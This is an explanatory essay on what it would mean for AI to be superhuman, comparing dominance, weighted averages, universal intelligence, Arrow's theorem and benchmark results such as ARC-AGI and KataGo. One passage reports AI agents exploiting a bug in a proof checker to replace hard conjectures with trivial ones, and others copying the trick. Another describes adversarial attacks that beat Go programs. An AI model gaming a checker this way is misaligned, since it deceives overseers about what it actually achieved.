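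Scoring above the median on all ten faculties doesn't necessarily mean dominating half of humanity. A system exactly at the median on every faculty dominates only the people who are no better than the median at any of them. If scores on the ten faculties were independent, that would be about one person in a thousand. The share would be larger if people who did badly on one faculty tended to do badly on the others.

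This method still needs composite scores, because someone has to combine the results of many memory tasks into one score for memory. Burnell and colleagues discuss averaging them or using a statistical model. Weights therefore still matter within each faculty, but a brilliant memory can't compensate for poor reasoning. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a mathematical preprint, is stricter. It scores an agent on each family of tasks by its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the agent reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family. Thresholds partly solve the problem of margins, since narrow wins elsewhere can't make up for a score of zero.

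### DeepMind's 2026 definition of superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, gives the fullest recent version of the "virtually everything" view. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote this paper and the two earlier DeepMind papers. AGI as defined here corresponds to the "Competent" level of the 2023 scheme. The definition of ASI is stricter than that scheme's top level, because a system must outperform large groups of experts, rather than every individual, at virtually everything.

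Genewein and colleagues chose groups for the comparison partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so comparing it with one person would be odd. The group may organize itself however works best, including by giving the whole job to its most talented member. This matters for tasks such as chess, where thousands of other players would not help the world champion. On larger problems, the tens of thousands of experts, with their ten years and the technology of 2010, would resemble a specialized research field or a large corporation.

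The two definitions are far apart. A system that matched human experts at a broad range of tasks, but never exceeded them, would be far beyond the median person and still fall short of ASI. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, since no one person is an expert in everything. The machine that comes second at ten tasks would be in this position.

They expect real systems to be better at some tasks than others, and progress to be uneven too. The theoretical measure that inspired their definitions, Legg and Hutter's average over all computable tasks, can be the same for two agents with very different strengths and weaknesses. An average alone therefore can't show that a system is better at virtually everything. To qualify as an ASI, an uneven system must outperform the expert group on nearly all of its weakest tasks, however far ahead it is on others.

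Taken literally, "better" is also impossible at tasks where people already get a perfect score, such as adding two small numbers or never losing at tic-tac-toe. The definition of dominance deals with this by accepting a tie, and the requirement that an ASI also work faster than people would often break the tie.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on the comparison with tens of thousands of experts would be completely impractical, because they would take years and need enormous numbers of people. They call designing a finite test for general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem. Their suggested substitutes include competitions between AI systems, as in computer chess, and open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though feedback on such goals is slow and sparse.

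History may provide some of the missing evidence. By 2010, whole research fields had worked on some problems for decades without solving them. A machine that quickly solved many such problems, in many fields, would go some way toward meeting the definition. The comparison wouldn't be entirely fair, because the machine could also use what people learned after 2010.

Test results are useful only if the scoring rule works. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and some other agents copied the trick. The cheating agents would have looked like very strong mathematicians to anyone who saw only the checker's scores.

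### Who chooses the tasks?

Critics can object that the choice of "domains of interest" determines whether a system counts as superhuman. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. They criticize OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. But people disagree about what is valuable. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in its list of definitions Attard-Frost's account of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", in which the people who measure intelligence help to construct it.

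The choice of tasks can change the ranking in the invented table. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks from the requirements for AGI because robotics seems to lag behind other abilities. If that rule removes the kitchen from the list, the machine leads the person by 95 to 40, 95 to 90 and 99 to 50 on the remaining tasks, so it dominates the person where the two were previously unranked. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements in one of their ten faculties, so even researchers at the same company draw the boundary differently.

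Who defines "superhuman" matters because the company that writes the definition may also sell the systems it applies to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the 2023 levels for making generality explicit, but notes that the choice of tests, the certification of results and any later revisions remain linked to Google DeepMind. There is no established procedure for revisions, so the company could change the tests when a result was inconvenient.

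This is a good reason to have independent people choose the list of tasks before anyone sees the results, but a weaker reason to call the definition meaningless. Two people who disagree about whether cooking belongs on the list can still agree that a machine is ahead on the list without cooking and behind on cooking. If it is ahead on every list that either of them would accept, their disagreement doesn't affect whether it counts as superhuman.

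### Is it arbitrary to leave out echolocation?

A list of human tasks will leave out most of what bats do with echoes. This definition is therefore open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about human-level intelligence, that it favors what our species is good at. The best reply is that "superhuman" openly refers to humans.

The same method works for other species. We could call an agent "superbat" if it is better than bats at virtually everything bats do. People are not superbat, since without equipment they can't fly or catch moths in the dark, and bats are not superhuman, since they can't read or play chess. Neither fact means that one species is more intelligent than the other. The list of human tasks would be arbitrary only if someone used it to rank all minds and concluded that people rank highest.

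People do care about some things that bats are good at, such as finding the way in the dark. If any method is allowed, a bat beats an unaided person at this, though a person with a flashlight might do better. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should be allowed tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with people driving cars that have modern safety features, because those are the drivers it would replace.

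Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the list to tasks of "current and future human interest". They mention a strict boundary and a gradual one that makes uninteresting tasks count for less. But future interests are hard to predict, and a powerful machine might change them. Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might have skills people lack entirely, such as communicating with animals. These skills would make it superhuman in further ways, but they couldn't make up for being worse than people at most of what people do.

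### Would one lasting human advantage defeat the claim?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI. If they are right, no machine will ever dominate people across all tasks, and Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at "all" intellectual activities, will never exist. A definition that says "virtually all" allows for an exception, but some exceptions would weaken it more than others.

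Some human advantages are trivial. A machine can't win a chess tournament that admits only people, however well it plays. Being better at telling wines apart would be a real advantage, but it would affect few other tasks.

A weakness in learning or memory is far more serious, because it can affect almost everything. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides cognition into ten domains, based on a standard theory of human abilities, and finds that current AI systems are much stronger in some domains than in others. One gap it identifies is continual learning. A system that can't keep learning has to relearn the context each time someone uses it. Developers can hide this problem by having the system look up documents, using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create a "brittle illusion of general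 capability".

A system might outperform people on 95% of a list of short tasks and still be unable to do a job that lasts for months. If the list contained more long tasks, the same weakness would cause many more failures. A system with this weakness can be better at "virtually everything" only if the weakness affects few tasks, and testers can't find that out from a list that leaves out the tasks it would affect.

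## The view that intelligence is a weighted average over tasks

Counting wins leaves many pairs of agents unranked and ignores how large each win is. A weighted average avoids both problems. Each task *i* gets a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to one. An agent's composite score is the sum of *wᵢaᵢ* over all tasks, where *aᵢ* is its score on task *i*. Every agent then has a single score, so any two can be compared. A machine counts as superhuman if its composite score is higher than a person's.

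### How much the weights matter

With equal weights, the average scores in the invented table are 79.75 for the machine, 68.75 for the person and 27.5 for the bird. Suppose we split working in an unfamiliar kitchen into two tasks, cooking and clearing up, and each agent scores the same on both as it did on the whole. The person then leads the machine by 74 to 69.8, although nobody's abilities have changed. The split raises the kitchen's share of the total weight from 25% to 40%. If the other three tasks share the remaining weight equally, the person overtakes the machine when the kitchen's share passes about 36%.

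Changing the units can do the same thing. If testers mark the kitchen task out of 200 instead of 100, the person gets 190 and the machine 60. The totals are then 370 and 349, the same as after the split.

The person's lead over the bird depends much less on the choice of weights than the machine's lead over the person does. The person trails the bird by 50 points at finding food but leads by at least 50 at everything else, so the person stays ahead as long as finding food has less than half the weight, however the rest is divided. The machine leads the person by only 5 points in reading and trails by 65 in the kitchen. The machine is certain to be ahead only if the kitchen has less than about 7% of the weight, and the person is certain to be ahead only if the kitchen has more than about 46%. Between those two figures, the answer depends on the other weights.

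When people disagree about how to weight the tasks, one option is to count A as more intelligent than B only if A's average is higher under every *admissible* weighting, meaning every weighting a reasonable person could accept. The economist Amartya Sen used this method, the intersection approach, to compare how well people's lives go when there is no agreement on exact weights for things like health and education.

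How many pairs the rule can rank depends on how many weightings are admissible. If only one weighting is admissible, the rule ranks every pair. If any weighting that gives every task some weight is admissible, the rule is the same as dominance. Suppose each task in the invented table may have 20% to 30% of the weight. The machine then ranks above the person, and the person above the bird. If the range is 15% to 35%, the person still ranks above the bird, but the machine and the person are unranked, because a weighting that favors reading and the kitchen task puts the person ahead.

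Like dominance, the rule can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because no single weighting does. People can still disagree about which weightings are admissible, but they have less to settle than if they needed a single set of weights. Someone who would give the kitchen 20% and someone who would give it 30% can agree that the person is ahead of the bird.

### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks and weights by hand. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from what they take to be common to many experts' definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turn this into a formula:

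Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
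| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

In one of their example environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A cleverer agent would keep count, notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Chess with a reward for winning also fits this framework, and so does training a dog with treats.

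Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They halve the weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. They justify favoring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that expect simple patterns score higher on average.

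A complex environment can be easy. If one gave the full reward whatever the agent did, even an agent that did nothing would succeed. The weights depend on how long a description the environment needs, not on how hard it is to do well in it.

The formula should be able to rank any two agents, including an animal and a machine, because it applies to anything that can receive information and act. It also explains why a chess computer doesn't seem superhuman. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would need reprogramming. Because Deep Blue does very well in one environment with a small weight and badly in the others, it scores below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical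 agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still describe a "continuum of machine intelligence" that ends in such an agent.

On this measure, a machine is superhuman if its Υ is higher than a person's, but nobody knows a person's Υ. No program can calculate K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing agents on a large random sample of simulated environments. They admit that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specializes in handling information from human senses. A bat's score might similarly depend on whether the testers presented signals as echoes or as flashing lights. *An Approximation of the Universal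 Intelligence Measure* (2011) says that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The preference for simple environments also has a drawback. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in those at or below 100 bits. A hundred bits can store about twelve letters of ordinary text. Describing the rules of chess almost certainly takes more than that, and so does describing nearly any job. A machine might therefore have a higher Υ than people because it was slightly better at very simple games, even if it was much worse at medicine or law. Agents that learn simple patterns well may also tend to learn complicated ones well, but that would need separate evidence.

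### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the reference machine. Switching between two machines changes every K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. But a ten-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter knew about this dependence but expected its effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

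Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that without such a restriction the effect can be as large as possible, and they call the measure "entirely subjective". In one of their constructions, a single environment has 99.9% of the weight. The agent's first action there brings either the maximum reward forever or nothing, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on that action. A similar construction can bring the score of any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the highest possible. It can also bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to zero while some other agent scores nearly 1.

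They agree that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation into some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard. An attempt to identify natural machines by how easily others can simulate them also failed, because the mathematical solution it needed doesn't exist.

This objection is serious if Υ is treated as an objective number, but weaker if Υ is used only for comparisons. A reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to one choice is like a school exam that gives nearly all its marks for the date at the top of the page. Everyone would reject such an exam without having a theory of perfect exams. The intersection rule could exclude bizarre machines and rank one agent above another only if the first scored higher under every ordinary machine. Someone would still have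 to judge which machines are ordinary, and the formula was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

If every reference machine is allowed, the rule cannot rank any agent above another. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. Whenever one agent seems to dominate another, they can construct an environment that behaves normally until the two first act differently, then rewards the weaker agent forever and gives the other nothing. A reference machine that gave this environment enough weight would rank the weaker agent higher. Both averages and dominance therefore require some restriction on which tasks count and how much.

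### The no-free-lunch theorem

Counting every problem equally to avoid these choices can give different methods the same average score. David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem of 1997 shows this for search problems in which a finite number of points each have one of a finite number of values. If every possible assignment of values counts equally, any two search methods that never check the same point twice have exactly the same average performance.

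Prediction has a similar limit. Suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair is followed by 0 in one and 1 in another. Any strategy, such as always expecting the second digit to repeat or always expecting it to change, therefore averages 50% accuracy across the eight sequences.

Bruce Edmonds argues that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes uniform weights, which their measure does not use. Some broader theorem might limit how well computable agents can do on their measure, but they know of none.

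Nearly all the possible problems in a uniform average have no pattern to learn, so experience is useless for solving them. But in the real world, dropped cups fall, seasons return, and people who spoke French yesterday usually still speak it today. An agent that uses such regularities will do better here than one that doesn't. The theorem shows that no agent can be better on average unless some problems count for more than others, but not that the choice of which problems count is arbitrary.

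### Arrow's theorem and the problem of units

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in words such as "healthy", which depend on several things at once. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, treat each dimension of health as a voter. Working out who is healthier overall is then like working out which candidate an electorate prefers, and they can apply the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. For intelligence, tasks would be the voters and agents the candidates. Someone might want a rule for combining the results to meet these conditions:

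- It uses only the order of the agents on each task, because scores on different tasks have no common unit.
- It ranks every pair of agents and never produces a circle.
- It works for any combination of capability profiles.
- If one agent beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two agents depends only on how those two perform, so testing a third can't reverse it.
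- No single task decides the overall order whatever happens on the others.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can meet all of them when there are at least three tasks and three agents.

Existing proposals give up different conditions. Ranking agents by who wins the majority of tasks can produce a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Dominance avoids circles but leaves many pairs unranked. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* considers ranking dimensions by importance. Applied to intelligence, this might mean ranking agents by reasoning and using memory only to break ties, which makes one ability far more important than the rest. A weighted average gives up the condition about order, since it uses the sizes of the scores and assumes that a point on one task is worth a fixed number of points on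 another.

According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, the theorem would make these words incoherent only if the words had to satisfy all its conditions. They conclude that there is often more than one acceptable way to combine the dimensions, which makes comparisons such as "healthier" vague. "More intelligent" is probably vague for the same reason, but it can still be meaningful, as "bald" is.

Multiplying scores instead of adding them reduces the problem of units. The fourth root of the product of each agent's four scores is about 64 for the person and 72 for the machine. If testers mark the kitchen task out of 200, both numbers rise by the same proportion and the order stays the same. But splitting the kitchen task in two still reverses the order, putting the person ahead by about 69 to 60. Multiplication also needs a meaningful zero on every task. The bird can't read, so its total is zero, the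 same as a stone's.

Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, consider the harder case where dimensions have different kinds of scale. The number of hidden seeds a bird recovers has a true zero, so one bird can find twice as many as another. Differences between chess ratings are meaningful, but a rating of 2000 doesn't mean twice the skill of 1000. A ranking of essays from best to worst gives only their order. Hedden and Nebel cite a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that seemingly plausible conditions for combining different kinds of scale contradict one another.

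Converting every score to a percentile would put all the tasks on the same scale, but percentiles depend on which people form the baseline. They also don't show how far ahead a machine is once it beats everyone, and scores in that range matter most for superhuman intelligence.

### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, gives a composite score that people can calculate. It aims to measure whether an AI matches a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% would count as AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors scored two OpenAI models:

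| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

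GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5's distance from AGI is much less certain because it depends on the weights. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97%, and if only the storage of long-term memories counted, it would score zero. The scores are also for models that are now old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses the framework but takes its scores from the original table instead of testing a later model.

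The ten domains have equal weights, but the abilities within them don't. Transcribing speech is worth 4% of the total and planning a sequence of actions only 1%, so if two systems differed only in that one could transcribe speech and the other could plan, the first would score higher. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that taking the list of domains from an outside theory makes it harder to change the standard to suit a result, but whoever applies the definition still chooses the weights and the rule for combining them.

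The same theory can lead to a different composite. Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out physical and sensory abilities such as touch, smell and movement, because they want to measure the mind apart from its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but its measure of generality gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of four kinds of reasoning. A system that reasoned perfectly but couldn't sense or move would score at most half. In the invented table, giving the kitchen task half the weight would put the person ahead of the machine whatever the other weights were.

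Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a high total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would, they write, have a form of "amnesia". They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, adding up the domain scores is the wrong way to combine them. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

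The score also can't show that a machine is superhuman overall, because it stops at 100%. A system that multiplies a million times faster than any person gets the same 1% for arithmetic speed as one that is just fast enough. The limit is sensible in a test for human-level ability, since it prevents a huge lead in arithmetic from making up for a poor memory. To measure how far a machine had gone beyond people, testers would have to remove the limit and decide how much being a million times faster at multiplication is worth.

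### Measuring how efficiently an agent learns

As an alternative, François Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently an agent acquires skills instead of how many it has. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that developers can get almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. If two programs play a new game equally well, one after fifty practice games and the other after five million, they get the same final score, and an average over such scores wouldn't distinguish them. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided that its developers hadn't built more knowledge of the game into it.

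Legg and Hutter also care about learning. They point out that a child may learn quickly and still know less than an adult, and that most intelligence tests measure what people can already do. Fast learning usually raises an agent's score in their formula, since an agent that works out an environment sooner can collect more reward. But they don't count efficient use of computing power as part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

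Chollet's approach better explains why skill at chess doesn't make a program intelligent, and it may be more useful for predicting how an agent will cope with untested tasks. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) lists learning efficiency among six leading definitions, though Chen prefers one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

Like the measure that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, Chollet's still requires a choice of tasks and weights. It also requires choosing which resource to count when measuring efficiency. Suppose a person reaches a certain standard at a new game after playing it 500 times over six months, and a machine reaches the same standard after playing it two million times in an afternoon. Which of them learned more efficiently depends on whether we count games played or time taken.

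## The view that comparisons should be made task by task

If a person needs fewer games to learn and a machine needs less time, both comparisons are clear, but it is unclear which of them learns better overall. Some people conclude from such cases that we should drop overall verdicts about who is more intelligent and claim superiority only at named tasks.

On this view, someone who wonders when AI will become a "human-level novelist" should ask in what year a book written by AI will first reach a bestseller list. Two forecasters who disagree about that year will eventually learn who was right, but they could argue indefinitely about when AI became a human-level novelist. A narrow question is useful only if its answer bears on whatever made people ask the broad one. Sales are an imperfect measure of a novel's quality, because bad books sometimes sell well, and readers might refuse to buy a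 good one if they knew that a machine wrote it.

### Better than whom, and at what cost?

A claim about a single task still needs a human baseline, but in chess the choice of baseline hardly matters because the best programs are stronger than any human. A typical serious player has a rating of about 1500, the best player in the world about 2840, and the best programs about 3700. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player with a lead of 860 rating points should score more than 99% in a long match. The exact gap is uncertain because the programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

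In radiology, it matters which people a program is compared with. CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in a comparison. It is presumably better than 99% of people, since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists. It is much less certain that it is better than most radiologists, because with a sample of only four, the share it would beat could be anything from about a fifth to nearly all. The definition of "superhuman" matters too. If it means better than every living person, and only one radiologist were better than CheXNet, the program would become superhuman when that radiologist died, even though it had not improved.

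Cost also matters in these comparisons. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles designed by Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on 100 of these puzzles. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, generating about 57 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. This cost well over $1,000 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5.

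It isn't obvious that o3 did better than people. It beat the average paid online worker, who scored about 64% on a similar set of puzzles. But it lost to both people who tried the private puzzles, who scored 97% and 98% according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition based on ARC-AGI. It also cost more than 200 times as much as a person.

The price of a given score can also fall quickly. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that o3 needed $200 a puzzle to reach 75%, and that less than a year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the same score for 49 cents a puzzle. An Anthropic model had scored 97.5% by July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That score is between those of the two human testers. Later that year, a small team won the main prize for a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, with 91.25%. Its system used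 open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). A claim that AI can match people at these puzzles therefore needs to include a date and a budget as well as a human baseline.

### Arbital's ladder

"Better" and "worse" are crude terms even for one task. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on a website about AI alignment and related subjects, distinguishes eight levels of ability within a single domain:

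| Level | Meaning | Arbital's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The machine can't do anything that its human operators can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | It is clearly weaker but makes some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | It wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
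| High-human | It performs as well as exceptionally good people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice can't improve its performance | Chess programs in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | It is far ahead of people, or wins in ways they don't understand | Computer arithmetic; Go programs in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers programs in 2007 |

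Arbital's standard for "superhuman" is strict. Deep Blue lost one game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, so it didn't always win, and Arbital dates superhuman chess to about nine years later. Its standard for "efficient" resembles a test that Genewein and colleagues considered and set aside, which is whether adding people to a system makes virtually no difference. For a while after machines overtook people at chess, a person and a program working together could beat a program alone. Arbital suggests that this advantage was disappearing by about 2016, but marks the claim as needing a source.

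These levels don't always come in the same order, because they measure different things. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is optimal without being superhuman, since people can play perfectly too. A program can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if its play shocks human masters but sometimes includes mistakes they can see. "Superhuman" depends on who wins, "efficient" on whether a person can spot an improvement, and "optimal" on the best play the game allows.

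### The Go programs' weak spot

The best Go programs turned out to be uneven in this way. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that defeats KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Programs trained to exploit an opponent's mistakes discovered the attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop. In the games the paper shows, KataGo loses the whole loop, and usually the game.

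People can use the same attack. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper used it to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at settings where top professionals can't normally beat them. The same expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server.

These results make it hard to rank Go players. The expert beats KataGo, KataGo beats the top professionals, and the top professionals would presumably beat the expert. Counting wins across several tasks can produce a circle like this, but this one occurs within a single game. A rating system that gives each player a single number can't represent such a circle.

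KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 program. The developer then added positions from that attack to the training. Another version won 56% of its games against the May 2024 program, even when KataGo ran about 65,000 search steps before each move. The extra training didn't remove the weakness, but it seems to have reduced it, since the original attack had a higher win rate.

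Whether KataGo is superhuman at Go depends on how the task is defined. It is superhuman if the task is to beat professionals who play in the usual way, but the versions in these experiments were not if the task is to beat anyone, including people who have studied its weaknesses. The first task matters more to someone choosing a training partner, and the second matters more when opponents have a reason to look for weaknesses.

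### Two scores on the same day

Details other than the opponents can also change the verdict. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the two sets of puzzles, consists of simple computer games without instructions. The player must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that the score compares the number of actions a machine takes with a human baseline. A machine gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

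On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same set of games, both reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it remembers. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and the score rose to 99.9%. The news site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than its best result in the first.

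OpenAI had already complained about the standard test in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% in the standard harness. The Decoder explains that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that using the same conditions for every company's models keeps the comparison fair. When Astra came out, many news reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that it made this comparison too.

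ARC Prize's rule makes sense for comparing models with each other, but it is less clearly fair for comparing them with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that removes the model's reasoning after every move gives it a handicap that people don't have. A harness can also help too much if its builders have already worked out part of the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game in a harness made by hand for the purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter is easier to defend because it adds memory but no knowledge of particular games.

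To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

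It is also unclear which human cost to compare with Astra's bill of about $19,000 for the whole set of games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

The results are still meaningful. With its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra was more efficient than the median successful player on nearly every level, but it fell well short of a full score when that reasoning was not preserved. These findings are clear and compatible, but "AI is now superhuman at ARC-AGI-3" doesn't accurately describe either of them.

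### Too many tasks to test

Someone could object to the task-by-task view that there are unlimited tasks, and nobody can test a machine on all of them. One response is to test a sample. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that evaluators of AI measure generality instead of intelligence, where generality means how broadly and reliably a system performs.

They think tests of intelligence rely on three assumptions: that a good system should be able to do many things, that a fixed set of tasks can represent them, and that some real inner capacity explains success. They want to keep only the first. They imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but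 may find that they need incompatible things. The third makes neither assumption and just aims for good performance across all the sports.

Dhar and colleagues' first formula defines generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution, *Q*. This is an average weighted by *Q*, so the proposal avoids the word "intelligence" but still requires someone to decide how much each task counts. Their statistical argument also depends on *Q*. They show that averaging over *n* independent tasks reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would give ten times the precision of one. But this holds only if testers draw the tasks at random from *Q*, and nobody can draw a random sample of the tasks that people will want done in ten years.

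Their second formula is an attempt to measure what an average leaves out. Two systems can have the same average although one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on some of the easiest. Let ψ(*h*) be a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, and let *h̄* be the average difficulty of the tasks at which it succeeds. The formula defines generality, Γ, as 1/*S*, where

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

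A system has high generality if its successes are close together on the scale of difficulty, and low generality if they are scattered. For example, a pupil who can do every exercise up to chapter five and none after that has high generality.

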